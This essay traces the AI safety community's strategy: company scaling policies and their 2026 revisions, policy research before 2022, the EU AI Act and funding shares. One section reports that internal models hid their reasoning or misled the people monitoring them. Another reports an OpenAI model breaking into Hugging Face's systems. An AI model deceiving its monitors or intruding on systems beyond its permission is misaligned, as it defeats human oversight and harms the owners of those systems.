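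Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The policy grouped the required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, loosely like the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were. This approach was attractive because people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it did.

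A framework of this kind resembles a regulation, except that the company writes the rule, tests its own model, judges the result and can change the rule. Saunders saw how much the drafting mattered when OpenAI prepared its own version, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023. The first draft defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included systems that could endanger all of humanity, but did not say whether OpenAI would release such a system. A senior executive asked the staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release systems at the two highest levels unless it could first reduce the danger.

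This was a success for insiders, since no outsider could have objected to a draft they had never seen. But the chief executive still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the advisory group. Saunders later resigned, as did many or all of the others who had spoken up in that discussion.

The frameworks had some practical effects. Anthropic (2026) reports that its policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund published with GovAI, the successor to FHI's governance programme, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. It also notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California,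 New York and the European Union.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. The main changes were:

| | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Protection of models from theft by the most capable states | A commitment by Anthropic, with an escape clause | A recommendation to the whole industry |
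| Future safeguards | Set for two levels ahead | Set for the next level only, with a public list of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not prove the risk was high. It had hoped governments would act by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary, but they had moved slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of those safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers would take the lead.

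That last argument applies the old case for founding Anthropic to the company's own promise to pause. If a careful company must stay near the front to do any good, it can never pause for long, so a commitment to pause conflicts with Anthropic's reason for existing. This conflict was there from the start, as the 2023 version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

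Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to a more favourable view. They had never thought a pause very likely, and preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would be so expensive. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Others were angrier, and according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

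The critics have the better case on trust, even if the new policy is more sensible. Many people understood the pause as a firm promise, and Anthropic did not correct them while it was gaining goodwill from that promise. A company can weaken its own rule in a blog post, whereas a public body usually has to do so openly and against opposition.

OpenAI's framework was soon tested as well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its rules in August, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks and an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI also added monitoring that increased its use of computing power by about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could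 find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

The framework probably did affect OpenAI's behaviour, since the company slowed a valuable product and spent a good deal on monitoring it. But both companies rewrote their rules as their models approached the levels at which the rules would become costly. They had respectable reasons to do so, because nobody in 2023 knew what models would be like in 2026. An outsider still cannot easily tell whether a company is changing its rules in response to experience or for its own convenience.

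Companies have since gone beyond their written promises in some respects. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any of the most advanced training runs that use trial and error. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its new public goals, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, about three months early.

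On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. News reports disagreed about what the company had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) said it was the model's release, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. A TechCrunch report, reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), said it was pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Either way, the company slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Caution may therefore cost companies less than they fear, although six weeks is a very short pause.

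### Employees' doubts in 2026

By then, many of the people whose presence was supposed to make the companies safe had lost confidence. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading account of it. Staff disagreed about whether the problem could be solved. Some wanted to keep the most advanced models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

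OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began during training, and that it might hold back even when this was costly.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so her article does not show what share of employees agree with them. It does weaken the claim that careful people inside a company can slow it down when necessary. Her sources have recognised the danger, as the community hoped they would, but many of them evidently do not expect to make the final decision. However, the public would know much less about these models if nobody who feared them had worked at the companies.

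### Faith in markets or a judgement about leverage?

The community designed companies in ways that a believer in free markets would have had little reason to choose. OpenAI began as a non-profit because its founders did not trust the profit motive with advanced AI. For similar reasons, a trust has a formal role in Anthropic's governance. Open Philanthropy's stated case for its grant was about influence and did not depend on markets producing good results by themselves. Alexander, who called himself "sort of" libertarian, wrote that he would swallow his pride and accept regulations that let only three big companies research advanced AI, and only slowly, if safety required it.

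The community therefore chose mainly by judging where a small group with some money and technical talent could have the most effect. But that judgement depended partly on how little it expected from governments. Three of McLean's interviewees said the community had underestimated public opinion and policy, and McLean writes that for a long time most people in AI safety considered governance a dead end. Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments among Rationalists and too little faith in people's ability to coordinate. The campaigner Holly Elmore suspected a less principled motive, that people had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was "the work that I also happen to find fun and interesting".

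Bernardi's explanation fits Open Philanthropy less well, because Karnofsky had a fairly high opinion of government in 2013. In its published reasons for the $30 million grant, Open Philanthropy compared OpenAI with groups that did research on risk, but did not consider what the money might have achieved in politics. It seems more likely to have overlooked political spending than to have rejected it on libertarian grounds.

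The community's leverage has also shrunk as the companies have grown. In 2017 a charity could get a seat on OpenAI's board for $10 million a year. Anthropic is now a public company with shareholders from outside the community, and Nolan reports growing criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic "once counted as its closest ally". Williams and Freund argued that if companies cannot slow down alone, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay moved in that direction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists proposed laws from the essay that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

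## What did the community do about governments before 2022, and was more possible?

Before 2022, a small group of researchers in the AI safety community, most of them funded by Open Philanthropy, studied how states, companies and international bodies should handle advanced AI. Most thought it was too early to campaign for laws.

### The policy researchers

The best-known group was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) asked what people should want from governments if machines far more capable than humans were on the way. They tried not to take a political side. For example, they asked whether superintelligence would give people of any political persuasion a reason to care more or less about economic equality than they do now, without deciding how much a state should care about it. They called this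 a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from every starting position.

Bostrom and colleagues gave some fairly clear directions for policy. They argued that, whatever your politics, the prospect of superintelligence should make you care more about safety research, avoiding a race and solving problems that need worldwide cooperation. They suggested that scholars and donors should study the possibilities for world government. But they also gave a reason for speed, since people alive today might live much longer if superintelligence arrived in time. They left concrete policies to later work, so the paper contained no proposals that a legislature could vote on.

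Dafoe then wrote *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the new field. He asked readers to imagine that a leading AI company expects to reach superhuman ability in areas such as hacking and persuasion within 6 to 24 months. Governments and companies would want advice immediately, so researchers needed to have it ready. He worried about permanent totalitarian rule, a war between great powers, AIs that do not share human values, and competition that gradually forces everyone to give up what they care about.

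Dafoe thought the right institutions, including informal norms, were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these dangers. Without them, he wrote, it might take "a technical miracle" to come through safely. MIRI had held almost the opposite view in 2010, when it thought a treaty was unlikely to succeed and saw technical work as the realistic hope.

He also described four possible international bodies. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would monitor countries' compliance and authorise sanctions, a third could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology. He considered the standards body "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", but neither he nor anyone else in the community seems to have campaigned for it at the time.

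In May 2018 Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that almost a dozen people were working on these questions at the group by then called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In its annual report, GovAI (2018) called the field "in its infancy". GovAI left Oxford University in 2021 and became a separate organisation.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019, was much closer to government. Its founder, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services and had earlier worked at FHI. Open Philanthropy was its main funder. CSET's researchers studied subjects that officials already cared about, such as China, computer chips and skilled immigration. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that immigration was the main area where AI should already be affecting policy.

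80,000 Hours also encouraged people to enter the field. In 2017 it published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. His "nearly comprehensive" list of places doing such work had eight entries, including three AI developers: DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI.

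Two years later, 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* drew on conversations with senior officials and congressional staff. It predicted that the US government would be a key actor in AI and said there was room for hundreds of people to build careers there. The aim was to get well-informed people into government before anyone knew exactly what they should do. Progress was slow, and around the end of 2021 the charity's career review *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* still counted only "a handful" of researchers working on these questions, compared with perhaps 20 to 50 working full time on technical safety.

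### Why they put research first

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) reported "a wide consensus in the community" against proposing concrete policies too early. He managed FHI's AI strategy programme at the time and had shown drafts to many of the people involved, including Dafoe, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser. He thought only three or four things were worth recommending to governments with any confidence: that they fund safety research, commit themselves to using AI for the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, set up joint research projects in neutral countries.

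He was unsure about almost everything else, including whether the United States should have a national AI laboratory and whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. In 2008 Yudkowsky had suggested penalties for damage, at least for a world in which most AIs had to be safe, so the policy specialists of 2017 were more cautious on this point than Yudkowsky had been.

Around the end of 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, gave the clearest explanation of this caution in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. He wrote that it was often unclear whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", referring to the plus or minus sign of a policy's effect.

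He illustrated it with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 per unit. A donor with other good options may then spend the money elsewhere, even though the grant is twice as likely to help as to harm.

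Flynn also worried that early mistakes would be hard to undo. Someone who has just lobbied for a law can't easily go back to the same politicians and ask for the opposite. 80,000 Hours warned that newcomers could easily make things worse by accident, and advised them to spend their first few years learning and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal".

The researchers also feared alarming the military. Dafoe thought that if governments merely believed AI would bring great military or economic power, they might take over its development and start a heavily funded race. He listed an "Einstein-Szilard letter", like the one that helped lead to the atomic bomb, among the events that might set this off. On this view, a campaigner who persuaded a president that AI could be immensely powerful might prompt a weapons programme instead of a safety law.

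Finally, they did not want AI risk to become a partisan issue. If one American party had adopted AI safety as its cause, the other might well have opposed it for that reason alone. Brundage commented on Flynn's draft that big new international projects might "politicize the issue more than might be optimal", and suggested that governments could instead subsidise developers who allowed inspections.

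### How good were these reasons?

The argument from uncertainty is sound as long as research reduces the uncertainty. Suppose that a good law does as much good as a bad one does harm, and that your best proposal has a 60% chance of being good. Passing it is worth 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2 of a good law. If five years of research would raise the chance to 80%, passing the improved law would be worth 0.6. Waiting is then better, provided the later campaign has at least a third of the earlier one's chance of success. But if the chance is still 60% after the research, the five-year delay has gained you nothing.

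The second case seems closer to what happened. Flynn wanted people to wait "until the overall strategic picture is clear". Three years later, Muehlhauser still had no concrete list of policy goals, because his expectations about their effects were "in a great deal of flux". A year after that, 80,000 Hours reported that nobody had yet properly defined the key questions. Flynn gave no test for when the picture would be clear enough, so his argument could have justified waiting indefinitely. His essay, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, is now labelled "No longer endorsed" on the Effective Altruism Forum.

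Uncertainty is also a much stronger argument against some measures than others. If you don't know which rules would help, you have more reason to want a government office that monitors AI, or a requirement that companies report what they are building. These measures would have produced information that the researchers needed, and a later government could have repealed them fairly easily.

The fear of starting an arms race was reasonable, but the community's silence could not prevent one, because governments could learn of AI's power from public events. China published a national plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, and that September President Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Dafoe himself thought the nearest thing so far to a "Sputnik moment" was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had beaten one of the world's best players in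 2016.

### Did they dislike the state?

This caution did not require a low opinion of government. Flynn listed some counterintuitive arguments he had heard thoughtful people make tentatively: that government regulation might turn out to be bad, that openness and competition between companies might too, and that invasive surveillance might turn out to be good. The last two run against libertarian views. Flynn also expected the community to need a "massive, rapid" mobilisation once it knew what to ask for, and he recommended careers in federal government, lobbying and party politics. In 2022 he ran for Congress in Oregon and lost the Democratic primary.

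Muehlhauser's example of harmful regulation also had little to do with incompetent officials. He feared that AI development would move to other countries, which could happen even with excellent regulators. Dafoe put great weight on institutions. The policy specialists probably viewed government much as other academics did, but they still did very little advocacy.

Like the older distrust of regulation, their approach assumed that a bad law is worse than no law. Someone who trusts legislatures more might expect them to pass a flawed law, notice the problems and amend it, as they often have with pollution and car safety. The researchers tended to treat doing nothing as the safe choice, although AI companies were growing quickly and would be harder to regulate later.

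Open Philanthropy was also less cautious about companies than about laws. It made its $30 million grant to OpenAI three years before Muehlhauser asked whether speeding up AI would do good or harm and could not answer. He counted a substantial part of that grant as work on governance. Whether a grant to a company trying to build transformative AI does good or harm is at least as uncertain as whether a campaign for a reporting law does. The difference in caution may come from the community's closer contacts in San Francisco, or from a belief that a funder can correct a company's mistakes more easily than a legislature's. Neither explanation requires hostility to the state, but either would have made the community more willing to take risks with companies than with governments.

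### An idea prepared in advance

Muehlhauser began his essay with a success story about government. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear facilities. Some of the weapons seemed bound to reach terrorists or hostile states. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on the problem. Its work included a report by Ash Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defence, and several colleagues.

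Shortly before the report came out, the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for Carter to present it to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect" and that the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks. The resulting Nunn-Lugar Act gave the former Soviet states money and expert help to secure or destroy their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

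Muehlhauser used this example only to show that policy work can greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, not to suggest that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons or urgently needed to be controlled in the same way. Still, the example supports his kind of grantmaking, because a foundation paid for research and the ideas were ready when politicians wanted them.

But Carter did more than research. By his own account, he stayed after the meeting to draft the bill with the senators' staff. This was advocacy, though quiet and without a public campaign. The two senators had already been working on a similar plan, so he did not have to win over sceptics. The lesson for AI would be to do the research, get to know sympathetic legislators and be ready to write a bill with them. Before 2022 the community put most of its effort into the research, though CSET and the career advice were attempts at the rest.

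CSET may have produced the nearest equivalent. In 2020 its researcher Saif Khan published a study of the semiconductor supply chain, which Muehlhauser listed among the work he had found most helpful. Khan later joined the Biden administration, which in October 2022 restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CSET's research probably made such controls easier to design. But the government's main aim was to hold back a military rival, and the controls worsened relations with China, which made the success awkward for people who had kept quiet about AI partly to avoid an arms race.

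### Openings before ChatGPT

Politicians showed some interest in AI well before 2022. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that drew on hundreds of comments from companies, researchers and the public. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that opposed early regulation, welcomed its recommendations as "largely benign". The report mentioned superintelligence, but said that human-level AI was at least decades away and that worries about it should have little influence on current policy. A month later Donald Trump won the presidential election, and most of the officials involved soon left.

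The community had little opportunity to influence policy, because the White House had heard about the danger and sided with the majority of AI experts, who did not think it was urgent. Better lobbying might have secured more money for safety research, one of Flynn's few firm recommendations, but probably not a binding rule.

Elon Musk made a much more public attempt. On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*). Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* quotes him as saying that people would not react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". He thought that would be too late, so governments had to act first.

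His proposal was modest. He wanted the government to first set up an agency to understand what was happening in AI, and then make rules to protect public safety. According to The Nevada Independent, he expected some companies to "squawk" and threaten to leave the country, but doubted that reasonable rules would drive them out. He pointed out that Boeing was still in the United States.

The governors' reactions were mixed. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised that Musk wanted regulations "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". But John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, told KPBS (2017) that he had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else he had heard that weekend. Others in Silicon Valley were sceptical. Korosec (2017) noted in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* that by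 early August Musk had taken a more pragmatic tone and was saying that governments should study AI.

Ducey's objection is close to Flynn's, although Ducey, unlike Flynn, was a politician who boasted of cutting regulations. Musk had a good answer to both, since an agency whose first task is to learn about AI makes sense when you don't know what you are dealing with. But no organisation in the community seems to have followed up with a draft bill or a plan for the agency. Hickenlooper would have been an obvious person to contact. He entered the US Senate in 2021, so someone who had got to know him in 2017 would then have had a friend there, much as Carter had Nunn and Lugar.

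Even with a good plan, Musk might not have got far. Most AI researchers disagreed with his warnings about killer robots, and he was also selling cars that partly drove themselves. A state governor could not do much about DeepMind, which was in London. A small federal office to monitor AI seems the most anyone could have hoped for.

Public opinion would not have been a great obstacle to regulation. In June 2018 Dafoe and his colleague Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 82% agreed that robots and AI needed careful management, while 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. People can easily agree that a technology needs careful management without demanding a law, and hardly anyone would have changed their vote over the issue. But the survey is evidence against the idea that regulation was bound to be unpopular.

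Dafoe observed in his agenda that public opinion had led to bans on genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, and that after Sputnik it had pushed the Eisenhower administration into a space race it did not want. These examples made him both nervous and hopeful. He wanted researchers to study what might provoke "overly reactive policy and regulation", and how policymakers could best engage the public when some event suddenly made AI important.

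### The EU AI Act

The European Union offered the best opportunity to influence AI regulation before ChatGPT, and one part of the community took it. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law covering AI across the economy. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire, and impose few new rules on most others.

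This approach left a large gap. General-purpose models, such as the language models OpenAI was already selling, have no single intended use. Under the Commission's draft, the duties would often have fallen on a small company that adapted such a model for hiring, rather than the large company that built it.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, lobbied to close this gap. It argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems directly and put responsibility on their developers, because they were best placed to find and fix faults. In November 2021 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, circulated the first draft to mention general-purpose AI, but it largely exempted the developers. Later drafts were stricter, and in early December 2022 the Council agreed a position that would extend some of the high-risk requirements to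 general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had been released less than a week earlier, so its success cannot explain that decision.

The final law of 2024 goes further, setting basic duties for developers of general-purpose models and additional ones for the most powerful, identified partly by whether their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. ChatGPT certainly helped to bring this about, and other groups besides the Future of Life Institute asked for it, so we can't tell how much the institute contributed. But its lobbyists were already in Brussels with a specific request when the subject became important, as Carter had been in Washington.

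This is strong evidence that more was possible before 2022. The Future of Life Institute only had to notice that an AI law was about to leave out the most capable systems, which did not require a complete theory of how humanity should manage superintelligence. Its request did not lock anyone into a bad rule, because officials and legislators rewrote the relevant passages several times over the next three years. It is too early to say how much the Act reduces the risk of catastrophe, and its critics think it burdens European companies for little benefit. But the early lobbying does not seem to have caused an arms race or a partisan fight.

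The case also helps to separate the possible causes of the community's strategy. The Future of Life Institute shared MIRI's fear of superintelligence, and Jaan Tallinn had helped to found the institute and fund MIRI. The institute differed mainly in its experience: it had campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2015 and was used to dealing with diplomats and the press. This suggests that skills and habits mattered a good deal. Most of the rest of the community was paying no attention to Brussels. When a reader asked about EU policy careers in 2019, someone replied under 80,000 Hours' summary that they were probably valuable too, but that few if any of the top AI companies were based there. This overlooked that American companies have to follow European law if they want European customers.

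### Had they underestimated everyone else?

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that the community had misjudged the rest of society by making "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". People who wrote about AI risk had usually assumed that governments would notice too late or do almost nothing. Barnett published his argument on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden's executive order on AI and during an international AI safety summit in Britain.

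One of his examples was a story from the previous year in which an AI helps create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who had written about this "sleepwalk bias" in 2016, had replied that people know what oil spills are and don't expect each one to be worse than the last. He thought a new technology that was rapidly becoming more powerful would frighten them much more. Barnett thought events had proved Schubert right. Within a year there had been an executive order, a summit, congressional hearings and a statement by leading scientists about extinction, although AI had done little harm.

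Barnett traced the mistake partly to the expectation of a hard takeoff. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team producing "a brain in a box in a basement". In that scenario, society would have no reason to regulate a few hobbyists, because their work would have no visible effects until it was too late. If AI instead improves over years and millions of people use it, they will have time to become afraid and demand rules.

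He therefore expected strict regulation whether or not the community asked for it. He gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would have sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He worried mainly about clumsy rules, and cited a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. Some people think that law has discouraged cryptography research. He wanted the community to concentrate on careful, expert-led policy and opposed broad public campaigning.

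Several commenters accepted that he had found a real mistake. One commenter, SammyDMartin, explained how intelligent people could have made it. If the danger of AI was obvious to you in 2021 and governments did nothing, you might conclude that they were incapable of acting. According to SammyDMartin, most officials had not seen or understood the evidence, and they reacted once they had. In the Alignment Forum's version of the discussion, another commenter admitted having been wrong about how much regulation there would be and how soon.

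The main disagreement was about what "by default" meant. Barnett thought the timing showed that language models had prompted the response, rather than a special effort by effective altruists. Ulrik Horn suggested that the community's earlier funding and research might be part of the reason politicians were acting. Siebe Rozendal agreed, arguing that years of work by groups such as CSET had made the danger respectable enough for famous scientists like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to take it up. If Horn and Rozendal were right, Barnett was advising people to stop their efforts because politicians were already acting, even though those efforts may have been part of the reason.

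Others doubted that the response would last or be strong enough. Harrison Durland asked how often such political talk had led to action, and feared that governments would water down their plans and move on to the next crisis. Greg Colbourn worried that nobody at the British summit had been willing to discuss a moratorium. Durland's caution about the White House looks justified, since President Trump revoked Biden's order less than fifteen months later. The European law and some American state laws fit Barnett's forecast better.

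Barnett was right that the community had been too pessimistic about whether governments would pay attention, but this doesn't show that early advocacy would have been pointless. The Future of Life Institute's work in Brussels was useful even though a law was coming anyway, because it helped decide what the law covered. Barnett's practical advice was much like Flynn's. In 2017 Flynn had advised against campaigning because nobody knew which rules to ask for, and in 2023 Barnett advised against it because he expected the rules to come without it. People in the community could apparently change their minds completely about what governments would do and still prefer research and quiet advice to a public campaign.

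## Where did the money go?

Donors to the AI safety community mostly funded research. From 2019 much of it was research on policy, but they gave very little to advocacy before 2023. Grants are better evidence of what people preferred than statements that institutions matter or that a good law would be welcome, because a donor who funds one kind of work has less money for the others.

### Shares by period

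The figures below divide the money among four kinds of work. Policy research includes forecasting and broad strategy, and advocacy means groups whose main purpose is to get measures adopted. Field-building means training, fellowships, offices and career advice that bring people into the field. Nobody has a complete list of grants for any of the three periods, so each row covers only the part of the record that someone has counted.

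| Period | Money counted | Technical research | Policy research | Advocacy | Field-building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | AI spending by MIRI and FHI in 2014, $1.75 million | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 2015–2021 | Itemised grants from 2014 to 2019, $128 million | At most 57%, including field-building | At least 43% | Little or none | See technical research |
| 2022 to now | Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2022, $72.3 million | 45% | 34% | 0% | 21% |
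| 2022 to now | 24 Open Philanthropy grants from about early 2025, $27.9 million | 19% | 64% | 10% | 6% |

The first row overstates policy research, because FHI worked mostly on very broad questions about humanity's future. It is also a poor guide to the years before 2013, when MIRI's conferences and training would have given field-building a large share of the money.

The total in the second row comes from *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of grants and other events published in July 2026. Two Open Philanthropy grants make up two thirds of that total: $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million over five years to found CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in 2019. The CSET grant alone accounts for the 43% shown in the table for policy research. Muehlhauser estimated for Open Philanthropy that 35% to 90% of the OpenAI grant supported governance work, and adding that part would raise the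 policy research share to between 51% and 64%.

In 2015 and 2016, by contrast, about 71% of the field's roughly $9.8 million in spending was technical. One funder's decision to found a think tank, CSET, changed how the whole field's spending was divided. This change is easy to miss in *A genealogy of AI safety*, which reports that governance money rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, because its yearly figures for this rise skip 2019, when CSET got its grant.

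### The 2022 grants in detail

The shares for 2022 depend heavily on a few doubtful cases. Open Philanthropy's public records list 47 grants for AI risk that year. The four largest were $14.5 million for alignment projects on deep learning systems, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research on trends in AI and their effects, $10.7 million to the technical lab Redwood Research, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety.

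The MIT grant could count as either technical or policy research, because it paid for work on how AI is progressing and what it does to society. Muehlhauser had rated an earlier MIT grant as more than 90% governance. The Center for AI Safety does research, field-building and advocacy. Open Philanthropy also spent about $72.5 million in 2022 on what it called effective altruism community growth, such as student groups, scholarships and shared offices. Some of this money brought people into AI safety, but it's unclear how much.

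| Choice | Technical research | Policy research | Advocacy | Field-building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT as policy research, Center for AI Safety as field-building | 45% | 34% | 0% | 21% |
| MIT as technical research instead | 63% | 16% | 0% | 21% |
| Center for AI Safety as advocacy instead | 45% | 34% | 7% | 14% |
| All the community grants added as field-building | 22% | 17% | 0% | 61% |

The same records can show that Open Philanthropy put almost two thirds of its money into technical research, or less than a quarter, depending on how the money is counted. The only result that holds under every way of counting is that advocacy received a small share, which reaches 7% only if everything the Center for AI Safety did counts as advocacy.

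### MIRI's early donors

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, Peter Thiel's charity. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Thiel appears to have stopped giving to the field after 2015. Spread evenly over MIRI's first 15 years, his donations would average about $108,000 a year. That is not much by present standards, but MIRI's total revenue in 2014 was only $1.24 million. An institute that small would have noticed the loss of such a donor, so it might have avoided work he disliked without being asked.

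Jaan Tallinn gave MIRI $1,631,447, almost exactly as much as Peter Thiel, though Tallinn's total includes later years. Tallinn's current priorities include liability laws and legal "speed limits" for AI, so his support for MIRI's mathematics doesn't seem to have come from a fixed dislike of regulation. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much as Thiel, and MIRI continued to do technical research. If Thiel's politics had kept MIRI out of Washington, we would expect some change when a funder with a better opinion of government replaced him, but MIRI didn't turn to policy until about eight years after his last known gift.

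Other large gifts came from people who had made money in cryptocurrency, a field with many libertarians. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $5.4 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists three anonymous Ethereum investors among its largest donors. One of them gave in 2026, by which time MIRI wanted governments to halt the most advanced AI development, so at least some rich technologists were evidently willing to fund that goal.

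### The first grant programme and the 2015 report

The Future of Life Institute used Elon Musk's $10 million to run the field's first large grant competition in 2015. More than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million. The institute invited proposals on technical questions, such as how to prove that a system has the properties its designers intended, and on liability law, privacy and the labour market. It also invited proposals for research centres that would compare possible AI policies by how well governments could enforce them and how much they would reduce the risk.

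Most of the winners were computer scientists, but the largest award went to a centre for AI strategy and policy at Oxford. In 2016, about 40% of the work the programme supported was on policy, strategy and ethics. Open Philanthropy's first AI grant contributed about $1.2 million to the programme. The field's first big competition was therefore quite open to policy research, although it did not offer money for campaigning.

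Open Philanthropy was still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time. In GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a preliminary report published that August, its researchers wrote that the risks and the policy options were poorly understood and that "advocating for regulation would be premature". They also considered whether money for the field might accidentally cause unnecessary regulation. They guessed that it would not, for three reasons:

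- More careful thought about policy would make unnecessary rules less likely.
- Governments might regulate AI anyway, and the extra attention could improve the rules.
- Technical research was particularly unlikely to increase regulation. If computer scientists seemed to be taking the risks seriously, other people would see less need for it.

The third reason is the strongest evidence in the funding record for an ideological reading. GiveWell reassured readers that technical research would probably keep the government away, but did not discuss the opposite danger, that regulation might come too late. A reader with an average voter's view of government would probably have worried about both.

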